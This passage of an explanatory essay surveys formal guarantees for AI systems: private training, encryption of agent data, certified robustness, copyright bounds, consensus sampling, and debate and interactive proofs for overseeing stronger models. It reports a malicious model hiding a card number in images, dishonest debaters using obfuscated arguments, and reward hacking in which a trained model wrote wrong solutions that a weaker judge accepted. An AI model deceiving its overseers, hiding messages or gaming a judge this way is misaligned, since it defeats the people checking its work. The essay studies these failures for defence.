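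Anyone can test a new definition right away by looking for an obviously bad system that meets it, as McLean and Lipton did. They can also try to prove that no useful system could meet it, and check whether it depends on something nobody can supply, such as a measure of similarity. A definition that fails any of these checks needs repair, even if it is widely used. But a definition could pass them all and still be useless, and researchers may only find out by spending years trying to build something with it.

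## Which properties of AI systems have been defined in this way?

The existing definition of differential privacy applies to AI. Training a language model turns a huge collection of text into numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour. Training is therefore a mechanism in the same sense as publishing a census table. If training is differentially private, no single passage can greatly change the probability of producing any particular model. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, and people have extracted memorized passages from many models.

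### Training on private text

In each step of ordinary training, the software computes how each passage in a batch would adjust the weights, then applies the average adjustment. Private training limits the size of each passage's adjustment and adds random noise to the total. A composition theorem then gives the privacy loss for the whole run.

Google trained a model with a billion weights entirely in this way and described it in *VaultGemma* (2025). Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 passages. The noise in each component of the total had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the most that one passage could contribute, which is tiny compared with the combined contribution of thousands of passages that share a pattern. The training text had about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so an average passage was used in only about four steps.

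The resulting guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 10⁻¹⁰. It holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power and a copy of the weights. Anything people later do with the model is post-processing, so the guarantee covers every possible prompt.

But the guarantee protects passages of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. For an article that fills ten passages, epsilon can rise to 20, which lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of 485 million. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times. Someone whose details appear on many web pages therefore has little guaranteed protection.

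Google tested the model on about a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each to see whether it would continue with the next 50. It found no memorization, although it had found some in every non-private model in the same family. Private training also made the model much weaker. VaultGemma answered 52 percent of a set of easy science questions and 11 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 71 and 40 percent for a non-private model of similar size. Google considers it roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Google released the weights, so at least one public model meets a formal definition of this kind.

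### Encrypting what an agent handles

Private training doesn't protect the records an AI agent handles in its work. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) protects these with encryption and treats the language model as the adversary. In one example, an assistant is supposed to send Alice the salary of Aron, whom she manages, but confuses him with Aaron and fetches the wrong record. A separate program encrypts every record before the assistant receives it, using a key available only to people entitled to see that record, so Alice gets Aaron's salary but can't decrypt it.

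The definition of privacy uses a simulator, as in zero-knowledge proofs. Everything the adversary sees must be indistinguishable from what it would see in an ideal process where it can access only authorized data. If an agent calculates something from several records, by default only people entitled to see all of them can read the result.

Privacy was preserved in all 914 generated test scenarios, while the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84 percent of them. The guarantee holds even when the agents make mistakes, because it depends on secure encryption and on someone having labelled each record with the right access rules, not on how the model behaves.

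### Pictures with small alterations

Attackers can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Randomized smoothing prevents this for alterations below a certain size. It runs the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and reports the most common answer, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁, and the runner-up has probability p₂. Then no alteration smaller than

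R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the reported answer, according to *Position* (2025). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change every value by about 1.1 percent of the range without changing the answer. The noise makes similar pictures hard to tell apart, much as noise does for neighbouring databases in differential privacy. An early version of the method used differential privacy in its proof.

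The adversary may know everything about the classifier and have unlimited computing power. But the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. It also assumes that numerical distance is a good measure of what attackers can do, yet rotating a photograph can change thousands of values and leave the object easy for a person to recognize. *Position* argues that such certificates do not yet make a model secure.

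The guarantees also cover only small changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on a standard set of small photographs. A method that Yang and colleagues published in 2020 gave correct answers for 70 percent of the photographs with a guarantee against changes totalling up to 0.5 across all colour values, which is half the change from 0 to 1 in a single value. For changes totalling up to 3, it did so for 29 percent.

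Certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). These runs are only a sample, so up to about one certificate in a thousand may be false, a rate *LipNeXt* describes as too high for security-critical uses. The Laplace-bridged method is nearly ten times faster, but smoothing probably still takes too much computation for most deployed systems.

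### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

A company that trains a model on copyrighted novels may want to show that the model won't reproduce them. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model trained without the work in question. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C, prompt x and output y,

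p(y given x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y given x).

Suppose the safe model would write a certain page of a novel by chance with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. If k is 20, the company's model writes it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the two models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and scaling the results up to add to one. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized poem half the time, and the two are otherwise identical. Each poem has probability zero under one of the models, so the combined model never outputs either. The shared behaviour accounts for half of each model's probability, so scaling doubles it, which gives a k of 1.

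In a test on language models with 350 million weights, k averaged 0.23 bits per token, about 7 percent of the uncertainty in the next token, and predictions improved slightly. But k varies between prompts and is largest where the two models disagree, as they do when only one has memorized something.

This definition restricts only what the model outputs, so unlike differential privacy, it allows the weights to contain the entire training set. It also allows the model to use a novel's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

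Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that even this narrower guarantee can fail completely under composition. For example, a contrived safe model could answer every prompt with a fair coin toss. Each prompt corresponds to one bit of the other model's training data, and that model answers heads 55 percent of the time if the bit is 1 and 45 percent if it is 0. Its k is only about 0.14, but 1,000 answers to the same prompt reveal the bit with more than 99 percent certainty, and repeating this for every bit recovers the entire training set.

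Cohen's replacement definition protects a user who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. He proves that differentially private training provides this protection if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item in the training data. But the bound is weak. With ε = 5 and 200,000 copyrighted works, the user's risk of copying could be up to about 30 million times what it would be without access to the work, so a risk of one in a billion could rise to about 3 percent. The proof doesn't automatically cover VaultGemma, because its training data can repeat documents and split them between passages.

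*Anchored Decoding* (2026) offers a more practical version of the original idea. It combines a capable model with one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and limits how far the combined output can diverge from the second model's. No one has to remove every copy of a work from the capable model's training data, but someone still has to make sure that the second model's training text is all public-domain or openly licensed.

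### Many answers to one attacker

One definition of safety against people seeking dangerous knowledge starts from composition. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking whether each answer is harmful repeats the mistake of ad hoc anonymization, because several harmless answers can together reveal something harmful. The paper instead measures how much an attacker learns in total. If the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a harmful question rises from p to q, the leakage is q log(q/p), so a rise from 25 to 90 percent leaks about 1.7 bits.

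Their definition requires the expected leakage over k answers to be at most ε, whatever questions the attacker asks. They prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Unlike basic composition for differential privacy, the theorem as stated covers only questions fixed in advance.

One method that meets the definition answers a random selection of questions and returns nothing for the rest. Suppose a single answer could reveal up to 2 bits, and a company wants to limit the total leaked over 100 questions to 1 bit. Ignoring the extra term, each response can leak 0.01 bits on average, so the model can answer only one question in 200, even for honest users. Better methods may exist, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method meeting the definition limits what honest users can learn when they want much the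 same information as attackers.

The definition assumes a list of harmful questions and answers, a set of beliefs attackers might start with, and a limit on how many questions they ask. A company would also need to know the most that any answer could reveal, which nobody can calculate for a current model. In these respects, the definition resembles ℓ-diversity more than differential privacy.

### Relying on the safest models in a group

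Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to list what is harmful. They assume that some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which, and that the others may be malicious. With three models, of which at least two are safe, their algorithm works like this:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the three models would produce that output.
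3. Divide the average of the two smallest probabilities by the average of all three, and release the output with that probability.
4. Otherwise start again, and give no answer after R failed attempts.

If the three probabilities are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014, the algorithm releases the output 92 percent of the time. If a malicious model gives an output probability 0.9 and the others give it 10⁻²⁰, the algorithm almost never releases it.

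The group's risk of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of its two safest models. Suppose those two models each have a one in a million chance of planting a security flaw in a program. With R = 20, the group's chance is at most 20 in a million, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

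The drawback is that the algorithm may often give no answer. If the two safe models share 20 percent of their probability, it gives no answer up to 12 percent of the time with R = 20. For long texts, even two harmless language models may share almost no probability, because each phrases things differently. The algorithm would then hardly ever answer, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. Their method works better for short answers with few possible wordings.

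It also limits the information a malicious model could hide in ordinary-looking pictures to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but the algorithm returned none in 30 trials. The limit applies to each answer separately, so with R = 15, which allows 4 bits per answer, 17 answers could be enough to leak the whole number.

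*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version also meant to identify unsafe models from failed attempts. The experiments in Kalai and colleagues' paper are far from a deployed system, and the guarantee provides little protection if most of the available models share a fault.

### A game for helpful and harmless behaviour

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to cover everything people want from an AI system. They use a predicate φ, a rule that takes a prompt, any accompanying data and the result, and returns true if the result is acceptable, which includes being correct, useful and harmless. They assume that φ exists but say that nobody can write it as a program, and they leave its content to each application.

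Their completeness game describes behaviour without an attack. The system is trained, an efficient algorithm chooses a prompt and accompanying data without seeing the model, and the result is checked with φ. The system is p-complete if the result is acceptable with probability at least p for every such algorithm. This requirement is very strict, because for any given question, one of those algorithms always asks it. A chatbot that answers 99 percent of ordinary questions well but always fails on one of them has a p of 0, not 0.99.

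The security game adds an adversary, who always chooses the prompt and may have other powers:

- seeing the model's weights
- altering the training data in some or all rounds
- altering the data that accompany a prompt, such as an email the system has to summarize
- querying the model before choosing the final prompt

The adversary wins if the result is unacceptable. A second predicate, ψ, rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to output that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus the failure rate allowed without an attack, which is 1 − p. If p is 0.99 and an adversary gets unacceptable results 4 percent of the time, its advantage is 0.03. A system is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is small.

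The main theorem is about combining two models. A proposing model produces a result that should meet one requirement, such as being useful, and a checking model decides whether the result meets another, such as being harmless. The user gets the result if the checker accepts it and an empty reply otherwise. Villa and colleagues prove that if the two models are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the combination is p-complete with p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.98, p is at least 0.97. Failure rates under attack also add up, so if an adversary can make the proposer fail 2 percent of the time and the checker 1 percent, the combination fails at most 3 percent of the time.

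This argument seems to have a gap. If the proposer gives a useful but harmful answer and the checker correctly rejects it, neither model has failed at its task, but the user gets an empty reply, which isn't useful. The bound therefore holds only if φ accepts empty replies in such cases, a condition missing from the proof sketch. If φ always accepted them, a system that never answered anything would be perfectly complete and secure. If φ accepted them only when no harmless and useful answer existed, the proposer would have to find such an answer whenever there was one, so harmlessness would no longer depend on the checker alone.

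The theorem also needs a capable checker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful request. Villa and colleagues accept that their checker may have to be about as complex as the proposer. A summary published by Microsoft, where one of them works, suggests making the checker's job easier. The proposer would have to cooperate by writing programs with enough structure and documentation for the checker to prove that they are safe to run.

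Villa and colleagues use their framework to interpret several existing systems for controlling what agents may do. But without a way to compute φ, nobody can show that a general-purpose assistant meets the definition.

### Does confidentiality make a model useless?

Villa and colleagues also claim that keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. In their confidentiality game, the adversary chooses all the training data except one item, along with two candidates for that item. It then sees the trained model and guesses which candidate was used in training. Suppose no adversary can guess correctly with probability above ½ + a.

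They consider a classifier trained on n labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Swapping the label on one picture changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2a. Swapping all n labels should make the classifier call cats dogs and dogs cats, but it can change the probability of any given answer by at most 2na. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at most ½ + na. If a is negligible, as cryptographers normally require, the classifier is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

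The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that differential privacy has this effect. The bound restricts accuracy only if the advantage a is below 1/(2n), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 pictures. Differential privacy is designed to allow a larger advantage.

A classifier can be both private and accurate. For example, suppose a program can already sort pictures into two groups and only needs to learn which group people call cats. It counts how many of 1,000 labelled pictures support one of the two possible answers, adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, and chooses that answer if the result is above 500. If all the labels are right, the noise changes the answer with probability of about 10⁻²², yet an adversary trying to identify one label is right at most 52.5 percent of the time. With a = 0.025, Villa and colleagues' upper bound on accuracy is 25.5, which is no restriction because accuracy cannot exceed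 1.

VaultGemma shows the same on a larger scale. Its epsilon of 2 lets an attacker guess whether a given passage was in the training data with up to 88 percent accuracy. A bound that high is far too weak to matter with billions of passages. The model learned from its data, though less than a non-private model would have.

The conflict is real for facts that appear in only one passage, because a private model can't reliably learn such a fact, whether it is someone's diagnosis or the answer to an obscure trivia question. This may partly explain why VaultGemma did so badly on trivia.

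## Can a powerful AI be made to prove that its answers are right?

An interactive proof can show that a particular answer from an AI is right, which none of these guarantees does. Its soundness holds against any prover, including a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, so whoever checks the answer doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it works. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team wanted to know whether theorems about such proofs could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth from a much more powerful AI.

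### How a weak verifier catches a strong prover

The best-known of these theorems is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved around 1990. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can demonstrate to an efficient verifier through an interactive proof. The two classes are the same, so an efficient verifier can check answers that would take it longer than the age of the universe to find.

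Much of the proof relies on a method called sum-check. Suppose a prover claims that the expression 3xy + x + 2 adds up to 14 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, when the true total is 13.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The right formula is 5x + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. To get 14, the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x + 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 10. The false formula gives 64 there, and the right one gives 54. The prover now has to defend 64.
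3. The verifier asks for the expression at x = 10 as a formula in y. The right one is 30y + 12, but the prover needs values that add up to 64, so it sends 40y + 12.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 7. The prover's formula gives 292. The verifier puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original expression, gets 222, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim passes a round only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. With 100 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. If it picked from about a trillion numbers each time, the chance of it accepting a false total would be at most about one in ten billion.

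### Models trained to prove their answers

A user can infer little about a particular answer from a model's average accuracy. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program that has been proved sound, meaning that on every question, no prover can make it accept a wrong answer except with small probability. But the model's ability to convince the verifier is measured only as an average over typical questions.

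They tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 18, and no proof can make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

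Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was nearly always right but could prove only about three answers in five, so a user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected many correct ones. Training with rewards helped but took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The working consisted of the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the proof. Models trained on this working could also prove some answers that needed more steps than they had seen, so they had learned to do more than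 copy the procedure.

This method needs a hand-written verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier as well. That avoids writing one by hand, but then nobody can establish soundness just by analysing a short program.

### Why human judgement seemed to need a second AI

Nobody can write a program that decides whether each passage of a legal contract is acceptable, so a company training a model to draft contracts has to ask people. Theorists represent a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Sum-check fails with an oracle because its last step evaluates the expression at points such as x = 10, even though the original question was only about 0 and 1. A lawyer can say yes or no to a clause, but can't answer a question in which x = 10. Chen,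 Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that this is why researchers turned to proofs with two provers.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposing answers and a human judge decides who wins. They proved that debate can also settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is efficient. This theorem still holds when the judge can consult an oracle.

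A board game shows why two debaters help. Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win within 20 moves, and Bob denies it. They play the game, with Alice as White and Bob as Black. If the claim is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can stop her. The judge looks only at the final position and doesn't have to consider the vast number of other possible games.

The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to see which gate Bob means and 3 more to see its claimed inputs and output.

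These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes on the small question at the end. They also assume that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real AIs don't have unlimited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her 100 claims is false. But he can't find out which one without factoring the number, which is infeasible. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into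 100 smaller ones, and he almost certainly ends up at a true claim and loses. This is called an obfuscated argument. Similar arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone trying to construct them.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a first solution, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Alice has to write out her complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check every step and point to a wrong one. An honest debater can therefore always win with a feasible amount of computation, and a person has to judge only a constant number of steps. Alice can't use the trick with the ranges, because she could never write out a search through all possible factors. But a programming AI would have to document why every piece of its code works, and many arguments are too long to write out in full.

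Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice go back to giving only part of the argument, but changed Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
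4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

When Alice correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, she earns points in proportion to the size of his error. In the example with 100 ranges, Bob can give each range a 1 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, Bob is probably wrong by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

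The theorem requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any small group of subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single error reverses it, and ρ is 50.

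If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to

Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. Alice therefore does best by being right as often as possible. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this is already about a billion. The guarantee is also only an average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer to one of them.

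The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Checking a few subclaims at random

In October the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob first calculates ρ, how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

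Suppose Alice falsely claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug. She must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a misdescribed study about a quarter of the time. Over d levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would then expose a false answer with 99 percent probability. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

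This guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better, because any such protocol needs a number of judgements that grows as ρᵈ.

Chen and colleagues had shown in July that some arguments don't need a second AI. Their single-prover proofs work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements changed. The number of judgements the verifier has to check grows roughly as 1/ε, so tolerating errors in 5 percent of them would mean checking some multiple of 20. They think many tasks could meet this condition if several people answered each question.

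Both approaches exclude arguments in which every step matters, such as most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest, which seems sensible when the two can be neatly separated.

### Debates between real models

The theorems show that honest debaters can win, but assume the AIs already know the answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should instead focus on what AIs can learn through debate.

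In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they trained the model only to win the judge's approval, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, arguing against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. When trained with the correct answers, the model reached 77.3 percent.

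The critic could also fool the judge. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

Human judges are far less reliable than the oracle in the theorems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one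 test, but most others showed no comparable gain.

Neither experiment tested the newer theorems, because the debates didn't break claims into ever smaller subclaims. People might do much better on the narrow questions at the end of a debate that did.

### What the judge has to be able to answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, but human reviewers make mistakes. Stable arguments can tolerate scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that most people share. The debate theorems define the right answer to the final question as whatever the human oracle says, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of contract clause, an honest debater wins by agreeing with them.

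People also want more from an AI than correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still disclose unwanted information in what they write. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent that, but ordinary debate does not.

All these methods need either a precise statement to prove or a way to break the question into parts that people can judge. For example, a greatest common divisor has a precise definition, and a contract can be divided into passages for a lawyer to read, although someone still has to decide how to combine the judgements. Nobody has yet supplied either for a claim such as "this AI will do what I want", which Aaronson gives as an example of something hard to formalize.

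## Why might such guarantees not extend to what an AI should do?

Semantic security, zero-knowledge and differential privacy all limit what an output reveals or depends on. Most of what people want from an AI is a positive property, such as being helpful or serving a user's intent, and such properties may not be definable in the same way.

### Comparing two runs of a system

We can state a leakage guarantee without knowing what a good output looks like. For example, a bank can show that its lending program ignores religion by comparing the program's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. To show that the program lends well, the bank would need to know who would have repaid, and someone would have to weigh bad debts against turning away reliable borrowers.

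The successful definitions all compare two cases: encryptions of two messages, a real conversation and a simulated one, or a database with and without Ann's data. Good behaviour has no agreed second case to compare it with. Goldwasser met this problem when she first tried to apply cryptography to alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says she doesn't know what "aligning with human values" means, because human values "seem to be a moving target". Aaronson has a similar worry about applying theorems like IP = PSPACE to AI. He suggests that stating "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically is "like, 90% of the problem".

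Villa and colleagues accept that nobody can write their rule for acceptable results as a program. They imagine a user who asks an assistant about her next meeting and is told that it is the one after her current meeting, which is correct but useless. They also expect different companies and governments to choose different rules.

Even one person who knows what she wants can't write a rule covering everything she might ask an assistant to do. Disagreement about values is a lesser obstacle, since a company could state its own rule and prove that its AI follows it. Some requirements on what a program should do are easy to define, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Leakage guarantees can also be difficult, because some need a reference that is hard to supply, such as a model that never saw a copyrighted novel.

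### Systems that do nothing

A guarantee against leakage always has to be paired with a theorem about usefulness, because a useless system can satisfy the guarantee. A cipher that sends the same row of zeros for every message is perfectly secret. A statistics office that always publishes the number 0 satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and an AI that never answers reveals nothing. To be useful, a cipher must let the receiver recover the message, and a statistics office must limit the error in what it publishes.

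The companion theorem may still be possible for AI. In encryption it takes one line to state, because everyone agrees that the receiver should get the message that was sent. Nobody can state it for an assistant because, as noted above, there is no agreed reference for what the assistant should do.

For some AI systems, doing nothing isn't safe. If an AI controls a hospital's oxygen supply, patients may die when the AI stops acting. Even a guarantee that it does no harm would have to specify much of what it should do.

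### Doing what a trusted person would do

Cryptographers do have a general way to define correct behaviour. In secure multiparty computation, several people compute a result from private information without showing it to one another. The definition, as in Canetti's framework, compares the real protocol with an ideal process in which a perfectly honest person follows exact instructions, called the ideal functionality.

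Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars and want to know their average salary. The ideal functionality is to collect the three salaries, add them, divide by three and announce the result. A simple protocol does this without an accountant, using arithmetic modulo 1,000:

1. Each person splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it. Ann uses 712, 105 and 223, which add up to 1,040, or 40 modulo 1,000. Bob uses 331, 480 and 239, and Carol uses 904, 77 and 79.
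2. Each person keeps the number in their own position and gives the other two away, so Ann ends up with the first numbers, Bob with the second and Carol with the third.
3. They add up what they hold and announce the results, which are 947, 662 and 541.
4. These add up to 2,150, or 150 modulo 1,000, so the average is 50.

If everyone follows the instructions, Bob learns only what the average tells him, that Ann and Carol earn 100 between them. But he can cheat by waiting for the other two announcements and saying 812 instead of 662, which makes the total 300. He could not have done this with an accountant, because he would have had to give his salary before learning anything about the total. The protocol therefore fails the definition. Designers can repair it by making everyone commit to their numbers in advance and prove in zero-knowledge that they followed the instructions.

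The definition thus guarantees both that the result is correct and that the salaries stay private. If most participants are honest, a protocol can also ensure that everyone gets the result. Otherwise, a dishonest participant may be able to learn the result and quit before the others learn it.

This is a positive property, and it holds no matter how participants cheat. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on the instructions. If Bob falsely claims at the start to earn 150, the protocol computes a misleading average, just as an honest accountant would. The definition also doesn't determine whether the median would have been more useful. One could define a good AI as one that does what a wise and trustworthy adviser would do, but nobody can write down that adviser's instructions.

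### Predictions that an auditor can't refute

It is sometimes possible to define good performance without writing down the right answers. Hospitals use programs to estimate a patient's chance of surviving for five years. These estimates are hard to check, because each patient either survives or doesn't, and only once. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a good predictor with a game. A medical board receives a patient's file and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss that comes up "survived" with the predicted probability. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test in an agreed class, the difference between

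Pr[the test outputs 1 on a real outcome] and Pr[the test outputs 1 on a simulated outcome]

is at most ε.

Suppose half the patients are women, 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men survive, and the program gives everyone a 50 percent chance of survival. The board could use a test that outputs 1 for a woman who survived or a man who died. It outputs 1 on 60 percent of real cases and 50 percent of simulated ones, so the program fails if ε is below 0.1. A program that predicted 60 percent for women and 40 percent for men would pass this test, but it might still fail one based on age.

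Unlike a leakage guarantee, this definition usually rejects a program that gives everyone the same answer, but in some cases it should accept one. Suppose it is already determined which half of the patients will survive, but no efficient algorithm can identify them from the files. Then nobody can compute a better prediction than 50 percent for each patient, and no efficient test can distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses.

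Dwork and colleagues consider four levels of access for the board. At the first, it sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can also query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. At the second level, the definition roughly requires that about 70 percent of the patients given a 70 percent chance of survival do survive, both overall and within every subgroup the tests can pick out. At the first two levels, a predictor needs to be larger than the tests by a factor of only about 1/ε², or 100 when ε is 0.1. For the last two levels, Dwork and colleagues prove under plausible assumptions that no polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε can bound the size a predictor needs. They take this as an argument for letting auditors query a program that courts use, because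 seeing its past predictions is a weaker check.

This is good evidence that this style of definition can cover positive properties. It works for predictions because hospitals can eventually find out who survived. There is no comparable record of what an AI should have done. A company could use the decisions of trusted people as the record, but an AI that matched them would copy their mistakes, and one that made noticeably better decisions would not meet the definition. The definition also assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. If doctors stop treating patients who are given a low chance of survival, the program changes the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

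### When the AI is the adversary

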